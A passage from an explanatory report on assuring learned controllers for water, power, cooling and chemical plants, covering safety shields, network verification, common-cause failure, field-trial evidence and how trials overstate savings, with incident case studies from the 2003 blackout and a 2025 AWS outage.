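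A correct shield can also allow a harmful series of commands. Suppose the scheduler keeps proposing no pumps at peak demand. When the reservoir level is 1.15 metres, the shield runs one pump and the level falls to 1.10. The shield must then run both pumps, which brings the level back to 1.15, and the cycle repeats. Each command is safe for the reservoir, but one of the pumps starts every half hour and uses up its 12 permitted starts in six hours. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) names such chattering as a typical drawback of safety filters.

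The remedy is to give the shield some memory. Once it has intervened, it could keep both pumps on until the level reaches 1.40 metres. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general solution. It adds conditions that make the filter steer the plant towards a target as well as keep it within limits, and demonstrates this on a driver-assistance system.

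### Verifying the network itself

Filters can also contain learned parts. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes a power-grid filter that uses a neural network to decide which of a learned controller's actions would break the limits on frequency and voltage, so that network needs its own proof.

Suppose the town wants to prove that a learned policy runs both pumps for every reading below 1.30 metres, at every hour and every electricity price. A verifier covers all these conditions at once, while tests can only sample them. Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of each *z*. If *z* can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the graph of the unit's output bends at *z* = 0, and the verifier encloses the graph between straight lines. The upper line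 is 0.75(*z* + 1), which allows an output of 0.75 at *z* = 0, where the true output is 0.

This slack builds up from layer to layer. The final range contains every possible output, but it may be too wide to prove anything. The verifier can narrow it by splitting a unit into two cases, *z* below zero and *z* above zero, and treating each exactly. Splitting 30 such units may leave about a billion combinations to check.

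*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to neural networks that predict the cheapest way to run a power grid. The networks take the demand at each point and output the voltage at every bus, or junction. On the largest grid, the network was about 60,000 times faster than the conventional solver. The researchers computed an upper bound on how far any voltage could go outside its limits, for every combination of demands between 60% and 100% of nominal. They also trained a second set of networks with a penalty on this bound. The table gives violations as a percentage of nominal voltage.

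| Grid | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proved bound | With penalty: worst of 5,000 tests | With penalty: proved bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 buses | 0% | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 3% | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 13% | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 1% | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

For the ordinary network on the largest grid, the true worst case lies between 1% and 5,300%. The upper figure mostly reflects slack in the calculation and is useless as a guarantee. The penalty narrowed the range to between 5% and 35%, but Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that 35% may still be too much for widespread use. The penalised network did slightly worse in testing, so the test results alone would have favoured the ordinary network.

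Their best result is for the 57-bus grid, where they proved that the penalised network never overloads a line under any permitted demand. They are less concerned about violations of generator limits, because an operator can simply cap a generator's setpoint but can't do the same for a voltage or a line flow.

These networks are small, with three hidden layers of at most 250 units. The proofs cover one moment at a time, so they don't show that generators can move from one setpoint to the next quickly enough. Proving how a grid behaves after a disturbance is even harder. *Power System CBFs* cites a verification of a standard 30-bus grid that did not simplify the grid's model. Two papers on neural networks that assess stability, *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) and *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis*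 (2026), use formal proofs for small systems and sampling for larger ones. The 2025 paper argues that enough proofs for small systems and tests on medium-sized ones make validity for medium-sized systems "almost assured". This may well be right, but it extrapolates from examples, so an assessor should treat it as a test result.

Much larger proofs are possible for plants with a helpful structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, train networks to act as barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function *B* of the plant's state, with thresholds γ ≤ δ < η, that meets three conditions:

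- *B* is at most γ in every starting state;
- *B* is at least η in every unsafe state;
- if *B* is at most δ now, it is still at most δ one step later.

A plant that starts with *B* below δ can therefore never become unsafe. The method relies on monotonicity, which means that if one state is at least as high as another in every variable, it stays that way as both evolve. The verifier can then check only the corners of each region. For a network of simple oscillators connected like a 13,659-bus power grid, this took 13,666 simulator queries and about 13 minutes. On the same problem, one rival method gave no answer after 12 hours and another ran out of memory.

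A controller can easily destroy this monotone structure, as the reservoir example shows. With a fixed number of pumps running, more water now always means more water later. But suppose the pumps stop at 3.41 metres and there is no demand. A reservoir at 3.42 metres stays there, while one at 3.40 metres with both pumps running reaches 3.60 metres in 15 minutes, so the reservoir that started fuller ends up lower. Alavi and colleagues note that engineers can embed any system in a larger monotone one, though this may give looser limits. The certificates also hold only for the simulator that supplied the data.

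As of 2026, verification can prove useful properties of small networks and of large systems with special structure. It doesn't yet replace an external monitor for a complicated plant, and each proof covers only one version of a network.

### How a monitor shortens the testing

Showing by operation alone that the scheduler causes fewer than one serious failure in 100,000 hours would take 34 years without a failure. A monitor lets the town divide this claim into two smaller ones. Suppose the scheduler issues an unsafe command less than once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail to deal with fewer than one in 100 of these. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined rate is below

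1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per hour.

By the 3/*r* rule, 95% confidence in the first claim takes about 3,000 hours without an unsafe command, and 95% confidence in the second takes about 300 staged unsafe commands that the monitor and fallback all handle correctly. But the chance that at least one claim is wrong could then be nearly 10%. To have 95% confidence in the combined result, the town needs 97.5% in each claim, which takes about 3,700 hours of running (five months) and 370 staged commands (a few weeks on a test bench). The town can collect those hours fairly safely in live running, because an unsafe command normally leads only to a handover.

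The staged commands have to resemble mistakes the scheduler would actually make. If engineers test the monitor only with obvious mistakes, such as stopping both pumps at 1.05 metres, a perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch subtle ones.

### Common-cause failure

The multiplication is wrong if one fault can make both the scheduler and the monitor fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose one unsafe command in ten happens because the level sensor has stuck, and the monitor reads the same sensor. The monitor will miss all of these and one in 100 of the rest, or 10.9% in total. Unsafe commands then get past the monitor about once in 9,200 hours, 11 times as often as the town claimed. The 300 staged commands won't reveal this problem if the sensor was working during all of them.

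Direct testing can't establish independence either, because observing how often both parts fail together would take as long as the 34-year trial. The town has to look for anything the parts share, such as a sensor, a power supply, a network switch, a clock or a mistaken specification. It should then test the monitor with the faults most likely to mislead the scheduler. In this design, the scheduler and the fallback depend on the same two pumps, which is why a pump failure was so damaging.

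A second copy of the same software adds little protection because it has the same faults. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU*, a paper from a company that builds AI for engineering and operations, that these shared software faults are the main common-cause concern in digital control at nuclear plants. They also reject using a learned model's own confidence in place of an independent check, because that confidence has the same blind spots as the model.

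The usual defence against failures shared by the parts is diversity, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. At the reservoir, the scheduler could use an ultrasonic sensor above the water and the monitor a pressure gauge at the bottom. Diversity reduces common failures without eliminating them, as the overlapping failures in the 2021 power-network contest showed.

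A monitor that acts on a bad reading can also cause an accident. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false sensor reading. If the reservoir's monitor wrongly reads 1.2 metres all night, it will hand control to the fallback. Preventing an overflow then depends on the fallback's own sensor and the float switch, so those must not share the monitor's fault.

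### Lost savings and idle fallbacks

Safe switching levels raise pumping costs because they leave the scheduler less water to work with. Between 1.30 and 3.41 metres, it has 2.11 metres instead of 2.8. The difference is 345 cubic metres, or about 1.7 hours of running one pump. If the scheduler fills and empties the reservoir once a day, it can move that much less pumping to the cheap hours. Checking the level every minute would be an inexpensive way to roughly halve the loss, with switching levels of 1.16 and 3.60 metres. A faster takeover would reduce the loss further.

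A more capable fallback also lets the learned controller operate in more situations. Jäger and colleagues certify several fallback controllers for a mobile robot and switch between them as conditions change, because the main controller can take the robot only into situations from which at least one fallback could recover. For the reservoir, the equivalent might be a second fallback that can also open a connection to a neighbouring town's supply.

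Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, let the operator choose the trade-off. Their algorithm controls the pumps for a water tank and restricts the learned controller's commands so that, at every step *h*,

*R*<sub>*h*</sub>(learned) ≤ (1 + λ) × *R*<sub>*h*</sub>(trusted).

*R*<sub>*h*</sub> is the total risk so far, based on how far the level has strayed from its target and how hard the pumps have worked. With λ = 0.1, the learned controller may accumulate at most 10% more risk than the trusted one would have. A larger λ allows bigger savings. A fixed blend of the two controllers' commands provably can't give this guarantee unless it ignores the learned controller completely.

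Because *R*<sub>*h*</sub> is a running total, the permitted excess grows with time. After a week of 15-minute steps, 10% of the total equals the ordinary risk from about 67 steps, and the inequality alone would allow the learned controller to use most of it at once, so the town would still need a hard limit at 1.0 metre.

The better the scheduler works, the less often anyone uses the fallback, so faults in the fallback can go unnoticed. Suppose a fault such as a corroded relay disables the fallback once every five years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With one test a year, the fallback will be out of order about 9% of the time, which is enough to invalidate the claim that the monitor and fallback miss fewer than one unsafe command in 100. Monthly tests reduce the figure to 0.8%, which leaves almost no allowance for the monitor's own mistakes, and weekly tests reduce it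 to 0.2%.

The town could let the fallback run the pumps for a few hours every Monday morning. The test has to start the pumps, because only checking whether the fallback's computer responds would miss the corroded relay. Some sessions should include peak demand, when the fallback has the most to do. The sessions could also keep staff ready to run the pumps by hand. The town would lose a few hours of savings each week.

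## Field trials on working plants

In a field trial, engineers let a learned controller run a working plant and compare the results with those of the control it replaces. This can show whether the promised savings appear in the meter readings. The town could make a similar comparison if the fallback ran its pumps every Monday morning, since the bills for those hours would show what pumping costs without the scheduler. It would be a poor comparison, though, because Mondays differ from other days.

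### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a learned system that recommended cooling settings to Google's data-centre operators. The operators learned useful habits from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. They asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the software was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software then sent the most efficient combination that met its constraints.

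Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The software discards actions when it has little confidence in them.
- It checks its chosen action against the operators' constraints, and the local control system checks it again on site.
- A monitor watches continuously for broken constraints.
- If the software breaks one, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- The switch is smooth, to prevent sudden changes to the system.
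- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
- The old rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the software at any time.

Nearly all of these safeguards would work with any controller, learned or not. Only the discarding of uncertain actions relies on the learned model's estimate of its own reliability. Google also limited the software to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which is a sensible way to extend a controller's authority. But Gamble and Gao do not report how often the plant switched to its neutral state or what happened when it did, so the list is evidence of how the system was designed but not of how well it worked.

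Google measured performance as the electricity used per unit of cooling, compared with a historical baseline from before AI control. The improvement was 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growing supply of training data, which rose from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. However, their graph plots an average over the previous 12 months, which could rise even if the software learned nothing. Suppose the year before launch averaged 12%, perhaps because operators were following the software's advice, and direct control then saved a constant 36%. After nine months the average would be

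(3 × 12% + 9 × 36%) / 12 = 30%,

and the line would have climbed steadily all the way. A before-and-after comparison also credits the software with anything else that changed in the meantime, such as new equipment or a different server load. The 30% could be about right, but an outsider has no way to separate these effects.

Less public detail is available about what came next. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (September 2026), a survey, mentions later use of comparable methods in very large data centres, but finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (April 2026) described reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages. The best-documented successor to Google's system used a similar algorithm and was tested outside data centres, in the chiller trials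 of Luo and colleagues.

### Alternate days at two chiller plants

Luo and colleagues made a much better comparison than Google did. They ran one trial at a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Both therefore ran in similar weather, and each covered every day of the week once a fortnight, because a week has an odd number of days.

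The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the plant. They sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within the same group. This stops a controller from looking efficient just because it ran on cooler days. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had retuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the saving might have been larger compared with an average plant.

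These figures don't necessarily apply to a whole year. One of the trials ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August, so it included no winter or spring. The learned controller saved least when the weather was hot and the load was high, which is also when a cooling failure would do the most harm. The savings were probably smaller then because the equipment was running near capacity and the controller had few options.

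Only part of the controller was learned. Each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so stopping one was safe only if the others could cope for that long, but the learned model covered only the next 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules by hand to choose the number of chillers and left the other settings to the model. The trials are evidence for this combination, and a fully learned controller might not do as well.

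### Limits that both controllers broke

Luo and colleagues compiled the controller's 59 limits on commands and 24 on the state of the plant from earlier projects and many discussions with Trane and the building managers. Some were simple, such as a maximum chiller temperature, but one temperature limit was a formula with six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers. The managers would tolerate small violations of the limits on the plant's state, but the researchers found it very hard to get them to say how much energy a given violation was worth. The researchers settled on a cautious rule that made the controller discard any command its model predicted would break a limit.

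The plant still violated some limits, at a similar rate under both controllers. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the researchers revised them with Trane. The learned controller was therefore about as good as the old one at staying within ordinary limits, but this is little evidence about large violations, which are rarer and matter more. The revisions also make the violation totals harder to interpret, because the same temperature could count as a violation one month and not the next.

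The building accepted the learned controller's commands only after an operator had flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the plant broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if the software found no permissible command. DeepMind and Trane could also switch the controller off by hand. Trane then had to switch it back on manually, which gave someone a chance to find out what had gone wrong. Luo and colleagues mention that bad data sometimes caused a return to the old rules, but they do not report how many times this happened, which would have been some of the most useful safety evidence from the trials.

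### Testing whether a model responds to commands

The chiller model predicted well but did not account for its own commands, much as the village's model did not account for the pump. This fault would have been easy to miss. Luo and colleagues found it in the chiller model by testing cases where they already knew the correct answers.

They began with relationships that cooling engineers understood and the plant's records confirmed. At a load of about 200 tons of cooling, for example, two chillers use more electricity than one, and at 800 tons they use less. A test takes a recorded moment at the plant, changes one command, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the change in the model's prediction with the expected change. Early versions of the model did not react at all. The team eventually had a few dozen relationships, and combined the results into one score:

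the average of |predicted change − expected change| / (a typical size for that relationship).

This score, and not the prediction error, became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

The researchers then cut the model's sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and gave different predictions their own inputs. They also trained it only on data from the days when the learned controller was running, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. The learned controller's data were more informative because in about 5% of its decisions, or 14 a day, it deliberately tried a promising action whose effect it could not predict confidently, after discarding those it predicted would break a limit. Some of the changes to inputs and training data increased the model's average prediction error, which the team accepted.

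The village could run the same kind of test on its water-level model without running the pump. Pumping for 15 minutes adds 50 cubic metres, which raises the level by 10 centimetres compared with leaving the pump off. The village's model would predict no difference and fail the test. Such tests take little enough effort to repeat after every retraining. But they only cover relationships that somebody thought to specify, and an engineer who has misunderstood the plant will write a test that rejects a correct model.

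A model that responds correctly to commands can still learn to rely on a mismatch between sensors that maintenance could remove. At one plant, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F (about 7 °C). The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F and saved energy. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F and exceed the limit until the software detected the change or retrained. Luo and colleagues saw a sudden jump in readings after one recalibration.

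*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites these trials as its evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they are two experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

### A distillation column and a grid control room

The longest record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, a task that conventional automation had not managed. The instrument maker Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the plant, replaced these manual adjustments with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy sets the valves directly instead of setting a target for another controller, so it is not strictly supervisory control. But it replaced operators'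 decisions and went through the same stages of testing that a supervisory controller would need.

The policy learned in a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then compared its behaviour with past operating data and ran it on live data, partly to see whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes a further six months in advisory mode, during which operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the accepted settings by hand. The policy got direct control only after this period. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, fixed rules limited what the policy could command, and operators could switch it off.

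From 17 January 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. It resumed control after a maintenance shutdown. The plant passed to ENEOS Materials in April 2022, when JSR sold its synthetic-rubber business, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that operation stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. The steam figure applies only to the steam operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's consumption, and the companies compared the controller with past manual operation instead of alternating the two.

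By the 3/*r* rule, a failure-free run of 840 hours rules out only failure rates above about 31 a year. In 2026, a manager from ENEOS Materials told Yokogawa's user conference that the system had run for more than four years without model-related problems. If that is accurate, it rules out rates above about one such problem every 16 months, which is much stronger evidence than most learned controllers have.

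It is less clear which model produced that record. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that took over in April 2022, after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. The two accounts might refer to different shutdowns, but a buyer would want the dates of every version before adding up the hours. The buyer would also want to know what counts as "model-related", because if a sensor fails and the policy responds badly, the company could blame the sensor. All of these accounts come from the companies involved or from coverage that one of them paid for.

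These trials include nothing comparable on an electricity grid. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a learned voltage controller in the control centre of a Chinese utility, State Grid's Jiangsu company. The software exchanged data with the utility's energy management system every five minutes and could produce a command in less than 20 milliseconds, but the evidence that it works comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. That evidence does not establish that the grid ever carried out the commands, so it is closer to replay or shadow mode than to a trial. Running in a control centre does show that the software can read live data and respond in time. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who included staff of New England's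 grid operator, still considered real-world use of such methods underexplored.

### A month in an occupied house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers in one occupied house in Indiana. A house is not critical infrastructure, but the researchers were unusually open about uncertainty and what went wrong. Each controller adjusted the thermostat setting of a heat pump for a month. After correcting for weather, the researchers compared energy use with that under a constant setting.

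Reinforcement learning saved 20.9% and predictive control 18.1%. The 95% confidence intervals were 2.6% to 38.3% and 4.4% to 30.9%, so the trial can't show which controller was better, and either saving might be quite small. If days vary independently, halving the width of an interval takes four times as much data, so narrowing the first from about 18 percentage points either side to five would take about 13 times as much, or more than a year.

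The occupants also complained of discomfort three times under reinforcement learning, once while it was still adapting and twice midway through its month. The learned controller had kept the house cooler, so some of its saving came from providing less heating, which a comparison of energy bills alone would not have shown. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing it in another house would take six days of engineering, compared with nine for predictive control.

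### How trials overstate savings

Most trials of advanced cooling and heating control are less careful than this. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers covering 206 field tests in buildings. They judged that 71% of the papers used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. They were most worried about comparing the real building with a simulated baseline, controlling only part of a building, and testing for less than a week. The table gives average energy savings, weighted by the length of each test.

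| Choice of method | Commercial buildings | Homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated baseline | 23% | 34% |
| Measured baseline | 17% | 23% |
| Part of the building | 27% | 25% |
| Whole building | 13% | 23% |
| Less than seven days | 41% | 57% |
| Seven days or more | 15% | 22% |

The less reliable choice gives the higher average every time. Some of these averages rest on very few tests, including only four short ones in each type of building, and the buildings may have differed in other ways. The difference between partial and whole commercial buildings is better supported, with 66 tests and a *p*-value of 0.004. Khabbazi and colleagues removed the doubtful tests, and the remaining 53 showed average savings on energy bills of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

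Even the 13% doesn't measure learned control alone. Of the 104 papers, 90 tested model predictive control and 16 tested reinforcement learning; two tested both. Predictive control need not involve a learned model, and two-thirds of the papers that used it relied on linear models, mostly simple networks of heat flows between rooms. If a vendor of a neural-network controller cites this literature, some of the evidence is therefore about a different technology.

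A simulated baseline is risky because a building model's errors are often as large as the 10–20% saving the trial is meant to detect. Researchers also tune such models by hand, and Khabbazi and colleagues point out that someone hoping for a good result could unconsciously make the old controller look worse.

Short tests can mislead because a controller may use up something that its predecessor stored. In winter, a new controller can let a building's walls cool for a few days, and the old controller then has to use energy to warm them again. This effect is easy to calculate for the reservoir. Suppose the town uses 4,800 cubic metres a day, which takes one pump 24 hours to deliver, and the scheduler and the old control run on alternate days. The old control always ends its day with the water level at 3.0 metres, and the scheduler always ends its day at 1.5. On each of its days, the scheduler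 therefore uses 750 cubic metres that the old control stored, and the old control has to replace them the next day.

The scheduler saves nothing, because either controller would use 24 pump-hours a day if it ran the plant continuously. It appears to save 27% because the pumps run for 20.25 pump-hours on its days and 27.75 on the others. Switching every two weeks would reduce the false saving to about 2%. The town could also add the pumping needed to replace the missing water to the scheduler's total. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each switch, which may be enough for a chiller plant, but the reservoir's level carries the effect through the whole day.

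### Heat borrowed from next door

Controlling only part of a building causes a similar error, in space instead of time. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) analyses this error in a simulated building with two heated zones. An advanced controller runs the smaller zone, which is a quarter of the floor area, and an ordinary controller holds the rest at a constant temperature. For each degree of temperature difference, the small zone loses 45 watts through its outside walls and exchanges 90 watts with the rest of the building.

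Suppose the controller lowers the small zone by 2 °C. The zone then loses 90 watts less to the outdoors, which is a real saving. It also takes 180 watts more from next door, or gives 180 watts less, and the other zone's heating has to make up the difference. The small zone's meter shows a saving of 270 watts, three times the true one. In general, when energy prices change slowly,

overestimate / true saving = (heat flow to the neighbours per degree) / (heat flow to the outdoors per degree),

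which here is 90/45 = 2. A room with no outside walls has zero on the bottom of this fraction, so all of its apparent saving comes from its neighbours.

Khabbazi and Kircher simulated five very cold days and added up the costs:

| | Ordinary control | Advanced control of the small zone | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small zone | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 |
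| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 |

An 18% saving in one zone amounted to a 1.5% saving for the whole building. In 46 of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the earlier review, the controller ran only part of a building, and none of those papers explicitly corrected for this difference.

Heat from adjacent spaces inflates savings estimates less when a controller saves money by shifting heating to cheaper hours, because that saving does not come from the neighbours' heat. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, simulated a two-storey house over a whole heating season, with advanced control only on the ground floor. The ratio of heat flows suggested that savings would be overestimated by about 190%. The simulated overestimate was 185% with a flat electricity price. With prices that varied by time of day, it was 65%, with an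 apparent saving of $103 and a true saving of $62.

Both studies are simulations, so the exact amounts apply only to the buildings they describe. But in any connected system, as in these buildings, metering has to cover everything the controller can affect. If the town's reservoir shares a main with a neighbouring town, for example, its scheduler could cut the town's pumping bill by letting the neighbour's pumps move more of the water.

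### Savings compared with what

Even a correctly measured saving can be a weak reason to give a learned controller authority if something simpler would save nearly as much. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) describes a trial at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which predictive control cut the energy use of an office building's rooftop units by about 40% over 31 test days. The laboratory's engineers then programmed ordinary schedules to imitate the predictive controller and kept much of the saving. Anyone can read a schedule and check what it will do. The town might likewise run its learned scheduler for a summer, see that it mostly fills the reservoir between midnight and five, and set a timer to do the same.

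Costs are harder to establish than savings. Only 13 of the 104 papers in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues discuss the costs or difficulties of deployment. One commercial project took 239 person-days. Henze and colleagues report that Siemens and Johnson Controls ended their work on predictive control for commercial buildings, around 2016 and 2019, and think that either the business case is unattractive or nobody has demonstrated it clearly.

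The published record probably also overrepresents successes, because a company that switches off a disappointing controller after a month is unlikely to write a paper about it. *Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* (2025) reviews 73 real-world applications and considers predictive control the most ready for deployment. Apart from very recent papers, it includes only those with at least ten citations, and few people would cite a paper about an abandoned controller.

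### Safety evidence from the same trials

A three-month trial can measure electricity savings because electricity use is metered every hour. But serious failures are so rare that a trial will probably contain none, whether or not the controller is acceptably safe. Each learned chiller controller ran on alternate days for three months, or about 1,100 hours. Even if no serious failures occurred in that time, the trial would rule out only failure rates above about 24 a year.

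Running the learned controller on alternate days improves the measurement of savings but halves the time under learned control. The town needed 3,700 hours of operation to show that its scheduler rarely issues an unsafe command, which would take ten months on alternate days instead of five. The town could alternate for the first three months to measure the saving and then run the scheduler every day.

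Frequent switching has one safety advantage, which is that it tests the fallback. Three months of alternate days include about 45 handovers to the old controller. If all of them work, the town can rule out a failure rate above about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 successful handovers, or 600 days at this pace. These handovers are also planned and happen on ordinary days, whereas an emergency handover might coincide with a broken sensor or a lost link.

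A successful trial is evidence about the learned controller together with the safeguards and people around it. Google's software worked within a narrow range, and the policy at the Japanese chemical plant had interlocks and watchful operators as backup. Luo and colleagues found some faulty data only because they were monitoring their controller closely. A customer who buys the same software without the research team gets a different system from the one in the trial. Problems outside the algorithm can also cause failures. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial test building in which controllers often failed because of communication errors rather than their algorithms.

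Trials could still produce much better safety evidence than they usually do, with little extra work. The town's monitor already checks every command, so it can also record each takeover, the command the scheduler had proposed, and the water level at the time. The town would learn far more from a record of three takeovers in a month than from a statement that the reservoir never ran dry. Someone outside the vendor should decide in advance which events count, because afterwards it is tempting to blame each one on a bad sensor.

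The town should also compare how much water each controller kept in reserve. Suppose the scheduler cuts the electricity bill by 10% and never breaks a limit, but keeps the reservoir 60 centimetres lower on average during the afternoon peak. If both pumps then lost power, the town would have an hour less than under the old control to get them running again before the reservoir fell to its fire reserve. The savings would be real, but part of them would come from keeping less water in reserve.

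## Operating records, incidents and human supervision

After the three-month trial, when the scheduler runs the pumps every day, the town begins to collect evidence the trial was too short to provide. Over several years, the operating records will cover hot Saturdays, burst mains, worn pumps and mistakes such as a technician fitting the wrong sensor. The vendor will probably also replace the model, and the town can then compare the months before and after the change.

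Many incidents have little to do with the control algorithm. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, publishes lessons from grid disturbances. Two recent lessons concern a control-room system switching to its backup and a loss of telecommunications due to poor oversight of a contractor (NERC, 2026). A learned controller depends on the same servers, links and contractors.

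Besides operating hours and failures, the town should record the readings, the model version, the proposed command and the command carried out for each decision, along with any takeover by the monitor or an operator. That makes about 35,000 entries a year, which any computer can store. An engineer could then reconstruct an incident months later, which one expert quoted by Wilden thought most utilities could not do with their AI systems. Some entries are hard to interpret, however. If operators overrode the scheduler only twice in a year, it may have performed well, or nobody may have been watching.

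Published incident reports are a poor substitute for such records. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for learned supervisory controllers from public reports, because the number of plants that use them is unknown. Even an absence of reports would prove little. If each incident had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 5% chance (0.9²⁸) that none of 28 incidents did. The real chance of an incident becoming public could be lower than one in ten, since a company has little reason to publicise a fault that its fallback handled. Even Luo and colleagues did not report how often their chiller plants returned to the old rules.

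Two failures of conventional supervisory software are much better documented. Neither system was learned, but a learned controller's monitor, fallback or communications could fail in the same ways.

### The silent alarms of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced its origin to northern Ohio in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility, stopped working. It gave no warning that it had stopped, so the lack of alarms looked the same to the operators as normal operation.

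At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff restarted the main server by 3:08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the staff didn't check with the operators. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. People outside the control room phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators saw no matching alarms and discounted the early calls. For more than an hour, nobody in the room understood that the computer system had failed. The Task Force concluded that the operators could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of local demand. At 4:05 another line disconnected, and the cascade was essentially over about seven minutes later.

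The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program act in an unlucky order. Kevin Poulsen's *Tracking the Blackout Bug* (2004) reports the supplier's statement that the software had run for more than three million hours without exposing the fault. By the 3/*r* rule, that record supports a claim of fewer than one failure in a million hours. The claim may have been true on average, but an unusual combination of events and alarms triggered the fault, so it was more likely to appear on a bad day than on the ordinary days that made up most of those hours.

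Detecting the fault required a test of the whole path from sensor to screen. For example, a separate program could have opened a dummy breaker every minute and sounded a horn if the matching alarm did not appear. The same test after the restart would have shown that the repair had not worked. A monitor that only checked whether the server was running would have detected nothing for the first 27 minutes.

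The reservoir's design has a similar weakness. The fallback takes over if it receives no message from the control room for ten minutes. But if one part of the monitor keeps sending the regular "still here" message after the part that checks the water level has stalled, the fallback will wait indefinitely. The monitor should send that message only after completing a check, and engineers should test this by freezing the checking code on the bench.

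### Amazon's stale plan

The second failure began late on 19 October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the cause. DynamoDB is a database on which many other services depend, and computers find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan that assigns traffic to machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the latest plan into effect. Running three copies was meant to make the system more reliable.

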